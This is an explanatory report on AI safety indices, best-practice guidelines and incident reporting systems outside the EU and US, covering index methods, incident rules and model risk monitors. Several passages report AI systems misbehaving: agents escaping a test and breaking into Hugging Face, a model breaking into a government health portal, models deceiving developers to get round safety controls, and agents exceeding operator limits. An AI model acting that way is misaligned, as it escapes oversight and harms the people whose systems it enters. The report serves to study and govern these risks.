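# AI safety indices, best-practice guidelines and incident reporting systems outside the EU and the US

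## What are these three tools, and why do countries outside the EU and the US build their own?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm through error, misuse or unintended behaviour. Governments now rely on three tools to track this work. An AI safety index scores countries, companies or models on how well they have prepared. A guideline sets out what organisations should do when they build or use AI. An incident reporting system collects accounts of AI failures and passes them to a body that can act on them. The best-known rules come from the European Union and the United States, but governments, research institutes and coalitions in Asia, Australia, the UK, Africa and Latin America run or plan their own tools.

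### What a government learns from each

Most indices that rank countries are composite. Researchers choose a set of indicators, such as whether a country has a public body that tests AI models, then rescale the results to a common range, weight them and add them into a single score. A minister can use the index to see how their country compares with its neighbours and which institutions it lacks. Much of the score reflects preparation on paper, which may differ from what a country does in practice.

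A guideline is published advice with no legal penalty of its own. Some guidelines are for developers, the organisations that build AI systems, and others are for deployers, the organisations that use them. A government can describe good practice in a guideline without knowing how many organisations follow it.

Incident reporting covers things that have already gone wrong. The workshop slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, define it as a formal notice to a designated public body. They distinguish it from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Some national systems also accept reports from users and the public.

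An incident monitor doesn't need anyone to submit reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, started one in 2023 and builds it from press coverage. Incidents covered in the media are probably only a small subset of all incidents, because many never become public, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. Some entries involve no harm. For example, the OECD's *US Government Flags Anthropic's Mythos AI as National Security Risk* (2026) is a machine-written summary of officials' worries about how people might misuse a model with strong hacking abilities.

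### One failure, seen through all three

In a hypothetical case, a public hospital in a mid-sized country puts a chatbot on its website to sort patients by urgency before they arrive. A local software firm built it for the hospital using an American company's language model. One evening a woman types, in the national language, that her chest is tight and her arm feels heavy. Her word for the tightness can also mean indigestion. The chatbot suggests an antacid and an appointment in the morning. She has a heart attack that night and survives with lasting damage.

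The following spring, researchers publish a safety index. The country scores 61 out of 100, up from 54, mostly because the government has opened an AI safety institute. The score includes nothing about the woman or the hospital, and a country with a score of 80 might have had the same accident. The health minister can still learn from the breakdown that the country earned no points for incident reporting, which means the doctor who treated the woman had nowhere to send a report.

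The ministry's guideline on AI in health care, if it has one, is more useful to the hospital. Staff following a decent guideline would have tested the chatbot on phrases that patients really use, sent every mention of chest pain to a nurse and kept the conversation logs. An investigator can compare those steps with the hospital's records to see which ones the staff skipped. The guideline alone doesn't show whether this hospital, or any other, followed it, so the ministry needs an audit or a survey to find out.

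Only a report reveals the event itself. A good one would contain the woman's words, the chatbot's answer, the version of the model and the harm. If a second hospital with the same product sends in a similar account, the ministry has a pattern and the software firm has something to fix. This depends on somebody connecting the harm to the chatbot, and the cardiologist may never learn that his patient consulted one first. Counts of reports are also easy to misread. If one hospital sends ten and another sends none, the first may only have more careful staff.

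If a nurse had read the conversation in time and called an ambulance, no harm would have followed, and the OECD would class the event as an AI hazard rather than an AI incident. Many reporting systems would never record it, which is a loss because close calls are more common than accidents and do less harm. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near-misses can help show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once.

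### What an AI safety institute does

The institute that raised the invented country's score is a public body that tests AI models and advises the government on their risks. Its staff try to make a model fail or cause harm (red-teaming) and measure what it can do in fields such as hacking or biology. Developers usually give them access by agreement, sometimes before release. Most institutes cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model.

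Britain opened one of the first AI safety institutes in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Australia announced its own two years later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the Australian institute's job is to monitor, test and analyse new AI technologies, advise on changes to the law, support regulators and give guidance to businesses, public bodies and the public. The government expected it to start work in early 2026.

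Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has also written guidance, including AI-IRS, a framework for responding to AI incidents based on the premise that they are inevitable. Ordinary plans for computer failures assume that engineers can find out what a system did and why, but with AI they often cannot. Organisations that follow the framework therefore check whether staff can observe what the system is doing and whether they can contain it. If a hospital finds one dangerous answer from the triage chatbot and cannot tell how far the fault reaches, it may have to switch off everything.

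An institute's findings are less useful if people doubt its independence. The US counterpart, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Binding, voluntary, proposed

Press coverage often fails to distinguish rules in force from proposed ones. A binding rule is a law or regulation in force, with an authority that can penalise those who break it. A voluntary guideline may be just as detailed, but organisations are free to ignore it. A proposal is a recommendation or draft that no legislature or regulator has adopted. Governments also announce measures they have not yet written or passed, and these announcements create no duties.

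Three US agencies published a voluntary guideline on 16 October 2026 that lists ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They range from restricting an agent's access beforehand to notifying the government afterwards. Two lawyers predict in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* that the list will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If they are right, contracts, insurance and lawsuits will give it force without any change in the law.

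On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes a plan that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November for a new Australian regulator and "mandatory" reporting of AI security breaches. Neither proposal is binding yet. President Trump even called a set of voluntary principles that AI companies signed in September "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A start date and a penalty are better signs that a rule is in force than words like "mandatory" or "binding".

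Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days (Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting*, 2025). But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed many high-risk obligations until December 2027, or August 2028 for products such as medical devices (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The reporting duty is most likely delayed too. California's frontier AI law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if life is at risk, and the largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The White House declared in October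 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it named no penalty (UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). Its task force was still working on the reporting standards on 12 November (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

### Why other countries do not simply rely on these rules

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. China is the main exception, and its government regulates domestic developers. Britain has Google DeepMind, but the parent company is American. Elsewhere, hospitals, banks and ministries use models whose developers keep the test results and logs in another jurisdiction. Governments there depend on what developers choose to tell them, and when. For example, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told Australia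 only in September 2026 that one of its models had broken into a government health portal in June.

Foreign reporting laws would not help the invented country much. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The events they must report include theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. The law almost certainly does not cover bad advice to one patient. The October guideline centres on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits. It does not cover this case either, because the chatbot was doing what the hospital had asked, although it did so badly.

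EU law comes closest. According to Mondaq, the European Commission's draft guidance counts a wrong medical analysis as a serious incident even when the harm results from a doctor's later decision. But reports of such incidents would go to authorities inside the EU, which do not include the woman's health ministry.

Even large failures of frontier models may not have to be reported under existing rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform company. Californian officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. California will publish yearly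 reports from 2027, but its emergency office will anonymise and aggregate the incidents first, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A foreign ministry could hardly tell from such a report whether a product in its own hospitals had failed.

The American rules are also unsettled. No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. New York and Illinois have followed California with frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new incident-reporting obligations on developers, though one of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive, according to Broadband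 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress may therefore override the California law that another country might rely on to learn of failures.

Foreign testers may also miss local problems. Developers and the larger institutes do much of their testing in English and a few other major languages, and they concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A tester in London or San Francisco is unlikely to try a word that means both a tight chest and indigestion in a language with a few million speakers, or to examine a local use such as a crop-advice service that farmers reach by text message. An incident monitor that starts from international media probably has similar gaps, since it may miss a failure that only local radio covers.

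Separate national systems have drawbacks. The OECD argues that reporting must be consistent and interoperable across the world if operators and policymakers are to learn from failures elsewhere, and thirty national forms with thirty definitions would make that harder. A small country also has little power over a developer with no office there. These objections are strongest against separate national duties on foreign developers and much weaker against domestic work, because no foreign body is going to collect a local hospital's incident report or test a chatbot on the phrases its patients use.

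### The main efforts, as of December 2026

| Country or coalition | Tool | Publisher | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Guideline: Guidance for AI Adoption | National AI Centre | October 2025 | Voluntary |
| Australia | Reporting of AI security breaches | Federal government | 10 November 2026 | Announced, not in force |
| China | Guideline: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | National cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) | September 2025 | Voluntary |
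| China | Reporting of cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force 1 November 2025 | Binding, not specific to AI |
| India | Guideline: AI Governance Guidelines | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | November 2025 | Voluntary |
| India | National AI incident database | Recommended in the same guidelines | November 2025 | Proposed |
| Japan | Guideline: AI-IRS, on incident response | Japan AISI | Version 1.0 | Voluntary |
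| Singapore | Guideline: Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Infocomm Media Development Authority and AI Verify Foundation | May 2024 | Voluntary |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, with duties to manage safety incidents | National Assembly | In force 22 January 2026 | Binding |
| Vietnam | AI law, with reporting of serious incidents | National Assembly | In force 1 March 2026 | Binding |
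| UK | Guideline: Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | January 2025 | Voluntary |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | Guideline: Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN | February 2024 | Voluntary |
| Africa-based, worldwide scope | Index: Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa | June 2024 | Research, no legal force |
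| Latin America | Index: Latin American AI Index | Chile's National Center for AI and the UN's regional economic commission | Since 2023 | Research, no legal force |
| OECD | Incident monitor | OECD | Since 2023 | No duty to report |

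## How do indices score a country's AI safety, and what do the scores show?

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025) scores 40 countries on their readiness for the risks of AI. The lead author, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and most of the team works at research institutes in Beijing. The United States came first with 76.0 points out of 100, ahead of the UK (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Peru came last with 15.8.

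The scores mostly reflect institutions, laws, research and international commitments. Only one of the index's 12 dimensions, a count of AI incidents in the news, concerns things that have already gone wrong.

### What the Global Index for AI Safety counts

The team grouped the 12 dimensions into six pillars.

| Pillar | Dimensions | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents | The UN telecoms agency's cybersecurity index; the OECD's incident monitor |
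| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks and laboratories | The team's search of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws and regulations; technical and policy frameworks | The team's search of public information |
| Research | Safety papers; safety patents | A database of computer science papers; the UN's intellectual property agency |
| International participation | Government; industry; academia and civil society | Ten summits, statements and meetings |
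| Existential safety | Government; industry | The team's judgement of government plans; published grades for AI companies |

More reported incidents lower a country's score. The team searched for safety papers using keywords drawn from the International AI Safety Report with help from the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1. China and the US each produced more than a quarter of the papers. The team measured international participation by counting how many of the ten events and statements each country had joined. The US had joined all ten. Ten countries, including Norway and Sweden, received credit for only one, the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, an open letter signed by individuals.

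The existential safety pillar covers efforts to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Government plans make up 60% of the score, but the team found no government with such a plan, so every country got zero for that part. The other 40% comes from company grades, which cover six firms in the US, the UK and China. The best grade was a D+. Countries without a graded company scored zero on the whole pillar.

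Scores drop sharply after twelfth place, from 40.2 for the Netherlands to 27.9 for Argentina. The remaining 27 countries score between 15.8 and 27.7. The only countries with an AI safety institute or similar body on the team's list are the top eight and Argentina. Argentina's entry is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, for which the team cites a government announcement about new tools against cybercrime. Using AI to catch criminals is a different job from testing AI models. If the six pillars count equally and a listed body earns full marks, this unit brought Argentina about 17 of its 28 points, and the country would have come last without it.

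The list of laws has problems too. Most are general cybersecurity laws, as the team acknowledges, and some are only bills, including the American entry, a 2015 Senate bill, and the South African entry, from 2017. The list omits the EU's AI Act, although it entered into force in August 2024, and shows no relevant law for France or the Netherlands. Including the Act would probably have lifted Italy, Spain, Ireland and other EU members out of the bottom group. The main text also mistakenly names New Zealand among nine countries with both a safety law and a technical or policy framework, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore.

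### How the AGILE Index turns data into points

The safety index builds on a broader index from the same team, the AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index. The first edition appeared in February 2024 and covered 14 countries with 39 indicators. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 40 countries and 43 indicators. The indicators belong to 17 dimensions and four pillars: how developed a country's AI is, the environment for governing it, the instruments for governing it and how effective those instruments are. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

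Raw figures come in different units, so the team first has to put them on a common scale. The basic formula is:

score = 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's figure, μ is the average for all countries and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries differ (the AGILE report calls it the variance). An average country gets 50 and a country one standard deviation above the average gets 75. The team limits scores to the range 0 to 100. On some measures a few countries are so far ahead that the others would bunch together, so the team sets some scores aside and repeats the calculation on those that remain.

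Each country's score depends on how the others perform, so a country can lose points without changing anything at home if others improve or stronger countries join the comparison. The 2025 edition added 26 countries, so a small change since 2024 is not reliable evidence of progress or decline.

Large countries have an advantage on totals such as the number of papers. Zeng and colleagues therefore score both the total and the figure per person or per unit of economic output, where it seems appropriate, and average the two scores. For legislation, a country earns 100 points if it has a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 if it has published a draft and 0 if it has done neither. South Korea got 50 because it had passed its law but not yet brought it into force. Indonesia got 0 because it had plans for a law but no public draft.

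The team then averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars and pillars into the total, rescaling most dimensions along the way. It subtracts the score for exposure to AI risk from 100, so more incidents mean fewer points. When a figure is missing, the team takes last year's figure and adjusts it by the average growth across all countries. If there is no earlier figure, it estimates one from the country's scores on related items, so a government that does well on those items can score well on a subject it publishes nothing about.

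China overtook the US in 2025, scoring 70.1 points to 69.9, according to the comparison of AI indices in Levy Yeyati's *Are we ready for AI?* (2025). A year earlier, the US had scored just above 70 and China 68.5, according to *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, a summary of a China Daily article. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall in the US score mainly to a more lenient approach to AI law, and mention the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But in their appendix they still give the US as an example of a country with full marks for comprehensive AI law, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

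A lead of 0.2 points is also too small to mean much. The question about comprehensive law is one of three in its dimension, so lowering its score from 100 to 50 takes about 17 points off that dimension before rescaling. Even in a pillar of ten dimensions, this would lower the total by about 0.4 points, twice the gap between the two countries.

The broader pattern is more reliable. High-income countries average 58 points on governance instruments, compared with 38 for other countries, and 48 points on AI development, compared with 24. Poorer countries do slightly better on the other two pillars, partly because they have fewer recorded incidents and their citizens are more positive about AI.

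### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose researchers compare two invented countries on three indicators: safety papers, an AI safety institute and inspections of AI systems in use. Across all countries in the index, papers range from 0 to 400 a year and inspections from 0 to 100. Country A publishes 360 papers, has an institute and carries out 20 inspections. Country B publishes 160 papers, has announced an institute but not opened it, and carries out 90 inspections. The researchers rescale each figure to a range from 0 to 100 and give Country B half marks for announcing an institute.

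| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 90 | 40 |
| Safety institute | 100 | 50 |
| Inspections | 20 | 90 |
| Total with equal weights | 70 | 60 |
| Total if inspections count for half and the others for a quarter each | 57.5 | 67.5 |

Country A scores ten points higher than country B when all the weights are equal, at 33% each. If inspections count for half, country B scores ten points higher, although nothing has changed in either country. Country B moves ahead once the weight of inspections passes about 42%. Nobody can prove that 33% is correct and 45% is wrong, because the choice depends on what the researchers value.

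Equal weights are also a choice. If the six pillars of the *Global Index for AI Safety* count equally, the existence of a safety institute makes up a sixth of the total because it is the only indicator in its pillar. Patents make up a twelfth because they share a pillar with papers. An index can address this by letting readers choose the weights. Stanford University's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which compares the AI sectors of 36 countries, uses weights from a panel of experts but lets users customise the comparison.

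### A human-rights index with a different order

The Global Index on Responsible AI is based on human rights and published by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. The center released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The new edition covers 135 countries.

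The Global Center on AI Governance based its indicators on two international agreements, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the OECD AI Principles. According to the Center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, its researchers checked the framework with civil society groups working on digital rights and hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence. The experts gathered more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025. A local expert can read a decree that exists only in the national language, which a team in Beijing or Oxford might miss.

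The indicators cover government policy, civil society activity and enabling conditions. They are also grouped into five dimensions: AI in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. A country's total seems to be the unweighted average of its five dimension scores. Nigeria's dimension scores, reported in Premium Times' *Nigeria ranks first in Africa, 38th globally in responsible AI index*, average exactly to its total of 45.93.

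The Global Center on AI Governance found that rules on AI safety and security are growing quickly but mostly concern technical safeguards. Its experts found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries. Only 49 countries have a law, policy or other framework on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. Transparency rules are more common. 58% of countries have some, but just 18% require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses. The Beijing safety index has no dimension for government misuse, so a state that used AI to track its critics would lose points only if the press reported it as an incident.

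The two indices produce very different orders.

| Country | Global Index for AI Safety, 2025 | Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 22.8 | 74.66 |
| Italy | 27.7 | 72.71 |
| Brazil | 26.0 | 63.3 |
| United States | 76.0 | 53.34 |
| South Korea | 70.3 | 47.69 |
| China | 72.7 | 43.58 |

The two indices use different scales and different years, so their rankings are more comparable than their scores. Norway ranks 28th of 40 in the Beijing index and first of 135 in the other. This gap is partly because Norway lacks the EU law and the Beijing index gives weight to safety institutes. The rest is because the indices measure different things. South Korea has an institute that tests models, which helps with technical safety, while Norway does better on protecting rights. The UK ranks high in both, in second and seventh place.

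### Laws on paper and laws in use

Most indices give more weight to documents and institutions than to enforcement, which is harder to check. A researcher can quickly find out whether a country has an AI law, but learning whether it is enforced requires inspection records, complaints and court decisions, which many governments don't publish. Some of the documents no longer help to distinguish countries. For example, all 40 countries in the 2025 AGILE Index have a national AI strategy, so they all get the points for having one.

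The second edition of the Responsible AI index tries to correct this by scoring frameworks and their implementation separately. Its experts looked for budgets, oversight bodies, monitoring and other signs of action. They found such evidence in 55% of cases worldwide where a framework was active, and in 45% of those in the Global South. In Africa they recorded 170 cases of a framework covering one of the index's topics, and only 21% were legally enforceable. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that African governments had implemented about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only about 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Scoring implementation is a clear improvement on counting laws, but a budget or an oversight body is only a step towards safer AI.

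Nigeria's overall rank hides a wide gap between its scores in different areas. The country came first in Africa and 38th in the world, up 42 places. Premium Times reported that the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, called this "an important affirmation" of the government's approach. Nigeria scored 63.45 on trust and safety but only 23.65 on the use of AI in public services. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, adds that leading on governance is not the same as deploying AI.

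The Philippines has a similar gap in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. It scored 84.50 on policy capacity, 48.11 on AI infrastructure and 42.46 on development and diffusion, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025).

Incident counts also distort scores. In the OECD's news-based monitor, a country with a free and active press will probably show more incidents than one where newspapers ignore AI failures or dare not report them. Both Beijing indices subtract points for incidents. If the invented country's health ministry published an honest account of the chatbot failure and the press reported it, the country's score could fall, but it would lose no points if the ministry kept quiet.

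The same problem affects trends over time. The *Global Index for AI Safety* reports 366 incidents in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024, and describes the world's AI safety environment as increasingly severe. AI use grew quickly in those years, but so did press interest after the release of ChatGPT, and the figures can't show how much each contributed to the rise.

### Who does the scoring

The Beijing team scores its own government with money from a Chinese national science programme and Beijing's city government, and its AGILE Index puts China first. An index of 40 countries from Fudan University in Shanghai put China second after the US, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US*. There is no evidence that either team altered figures to please its funders. The Beijing team's safety index places China behind the US and the UK, which counts against simple favouritism.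 A subtler bias is more likely, because researchers know their own country's laws and institutions best and so may find more of them and choose indicators that fit them.

Other publishers have interests too. A Canadian public research funder and the British foreign ministry provided the main grants for the second Responsible AI index, which ranks both Canada and the UK. The Center's home country, South Africa, did not make Africa's top five. Yi Zeng is among the experts listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and his team used grades from an earlier edition of that company index to score countries. Experts in a small field often work on several projects, which makes their indices less independent of one another than they look.

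No government appears to publish an index of countries' AI safety. The nearest official equivalent is the OECD.AI Index, described in a technical paper that the OECD (2026) published in February. The index's 28 indicators measure how far member countries have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI, which covers much more than safety. Delegates from member governments discussed drafts of the paper, and the OECD promises a "government-endorsed methodology" on the project's page, *AI Index*. That gives the index authority, but it also means the governments being assessed had a say in the method.

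Some official bodies compare countries without ranking them. The State Comptroller of Israel's *2026 Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) describes how audit offices in about a dozen countries, most of them European, used a shared list of more than 92 questions to examine their governments' preparations for AI. State auditors can often demand internal documents that index researchers never see. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that China's government is building a safety benchmark that will score AI models rather than countries.

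### Do the indices agree with each other?

Indices that measure the same thing well should give countries similar scores. Levy Yeyati tested this with seven indices. Five measure readiness for AI or digital technology in general, and the other two are the AGILE Index and the first edition of the Responsible AI index. He calculated the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The average was 0.47 for the five general indices and 0.33 for all seven. Some pairs agreed closely, such as the Oxford Insights and International Monetary Fund indices (0.93). But the Responsible AI index and Stanford's tool had a correlation of −0.44, so countries that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

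Some of this disagreement is expected, because an index of rights protection and an index of AI research measure different things. The scores for innovation and research, which six of the seven indices include, are more worrying because their average correlation was only 0.58. Levy Yeyati accepts that differences in the countries and years covered may explain some of the gap. His figures for rank differences need particular care because the indices rank different numbers of countries. India came 4th on Stanford's list and 65th on the IMF's, but Stanford's list covered only 36 countries.

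Newer editions still rank the same country very differently. India was third in Stanford's AI vibrancy index (Business Standard, 2026, *India placed third in global AI vibrancy index after US, China*) but 34th of 40 in the 2025 AGILE Index. Kyrgyzstan has the second-highest score in Asia on the 2026 Responsible AI index, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China. Yet Oxford Insights ranked it 116th in the world and gave it 16 points out of 100 for policy capacity (Janob, 2026, *Kyrgyzstan ranks in Government AI Readiness Index 2025*). Both assessments of Kyrgyzstan concern government policy, so the gap is hard to explain by a difference in subject alone.

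Levy Yeyati argues that the indices put Latin America at a disadvantage because they are based on sources in English and on things that rich countries produce, such as patents, and miss uses of AI in informal businesses or on cheap phones. Uruguay, for instance, has excellent digital public services but only modest scores. To test for a regional gap, he compared Latin American and Caribbean countries with others at the same income per person. The region's countries scored about 9 points lower on the Oxford index, 6 on the IMF's, 10 on AGILE and 13 on the Responsible AI index. On the other three indices, the gap was not statistically significant.

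This shows that the region scores lower than its income would predict, but not why. Either biased indicators or weaker policy could produce the gap. Levy Yeyati himself writes that better measurement would not change the basic picture of a region falling behind. His regional averages also appear to count some countries more than once. They include 12 Latin American countries for AGILE, which seems to cover only six, and 58 for the Oxford index, although the region has 33 sovereign states. If the regressions use the same data, their results look more certain than they are.

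The largest gap was on the Responsible AI index, which researchers in the Global South run with local experts. This makes reliance on English sources and patents a weaker explanation for the gap. In the second edition, Brazil (63.3) and Chile (61.91) both scored higher than the US and Canada. Their strong results could reflect better evidence, new policies or the differences in method between the two editions.

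His other main worry is that governments will "invest for the index". A strategy document costs little and earns points at once, while training inspectors takes time and may earn none. One aim of Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy is to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. But the evidence that rankings have drawn money away from better uses is mostly anecdotal, as Levy Yeyati says of the Latin American cases.

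He proposes two tools to be used together. The first is a composite index built from the comparable parts of existing ones, with six equally weighted pillars. Anyone could inspect and change the weights. In the second, the Adaptive AI Readiness Index, every country would measure the same basics, such as infrastructure and skills, and then choose further modules to match its goals, such as economic growth or protection for workers. Governments, companies and civil society would set the weights together. Each country would track progress towards its own targets, and the index would not rank countries.

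The plan would remove much of the incentive to chase a rank. But a government that helps choose its own indicators can also avoid the ones that would embarrass it. The adaptive index would also make countries harder to compare, so he wants to keep the composite index alongside it. He suggests a 12-month trial led by three regional bodies, including the Inter-American Development Bank, with which he is affiliated.

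The index makers don't seem to have replied to him directly, but their publications answer some of his points. The *Global Index for AI Safety* says its team doesn't want to sort countries into "paragons or laggards" and hopes to help them recognise their gaps. Its ranked chart of 40 countries makes that hard to achieve. According to CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, Oxford Insights now scores public-sector adoption and resilience alongside policy, and counts oversight and ways for citizens to seek redress as part of readiness. The Responsible AI index's separate scores for implementation are the most substantial answer so far.

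Supporters also argue that imperfect measurement is better than none. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argues that good regulation depends on good information, and that indices such as AGILE can help build trust in AI. Some evidence suggests that governments use the results. EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* reports that the first Responsible AI index informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia. But EWMI is a partner in the project, and it is difficult to know what either government would have done without the index.

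## What do scores for AI models and companies add?

The hospital in the example can't use the country indices to find out whether the model behind its chatbot is safe. Scores for models come closer to answering that question. Testers put the same questions to every model and mark the answers by the same rules, so anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat the test.

A second run won't give exactly the same numbers, because most models' answers vary and developers update the models. A developer may also have trained a model on published test questions, which raises the score without making the model safer. Still, a second tester can look for such errors, whereas two researchers might never agree on how to value a draft law.

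### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The tests concern cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which a model acts outside human direction. Concordia AI wanted a regular series because developers' assessments of their own models follow no common standard, and most outside tests happen only once, so they can't show a trend.

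The platform gives each model two scores. The capability score reflects how well a model does on tasks that could help someone cause harm, such as exploiting a software flaw. The safety score reflects whether it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it and answers honestly. Concordia AI combines the two into a Risk Index, which can rate a powerful model with strong safeguards as less risky than a weaker model without them. The GPT and Claude families, for example, had consistently low Risk Index values in all four areas.

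Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model P scores 90 for capability and 85 for safety, model Q scores 80 and 40, and model R scores 60 and 55. R is off the frontier because Q is more capable and less safe. Q is on the frontier. P is also on it, despite being the safest of the three, because no model is more capable than P. Being on the frontier is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Most of the models on Concordia AI's frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They were far more capable than other models and about equally safe.

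The highest Risk Index reached by any model rose over the year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This measure reflects only the riskiest model so far, so it can never fall and is a poor guide to the typical model. The indices of three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control. xAI's Grok became much riskier on loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier on biology.

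The safeguards varied widely.

| Test | What it measures | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry requests | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
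| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 methods of getting round safeguards | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology tests measure much the same thing, but 40% of models passed the 80% mark on one and only 15% on the other. The choice of indicators therefore affects these scores too.

The capability results quickly became outdated. The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose from 25 to 40 in the year to autumn 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

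Concordia AI's own later findings are also more worrying. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This rise is far steeper than the 17% to 50% in the first report, but the new version could account for some of it if the tests or the formula changed.

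### A benchmark from a Chinese state institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. The first version covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and CAICT tests for both.

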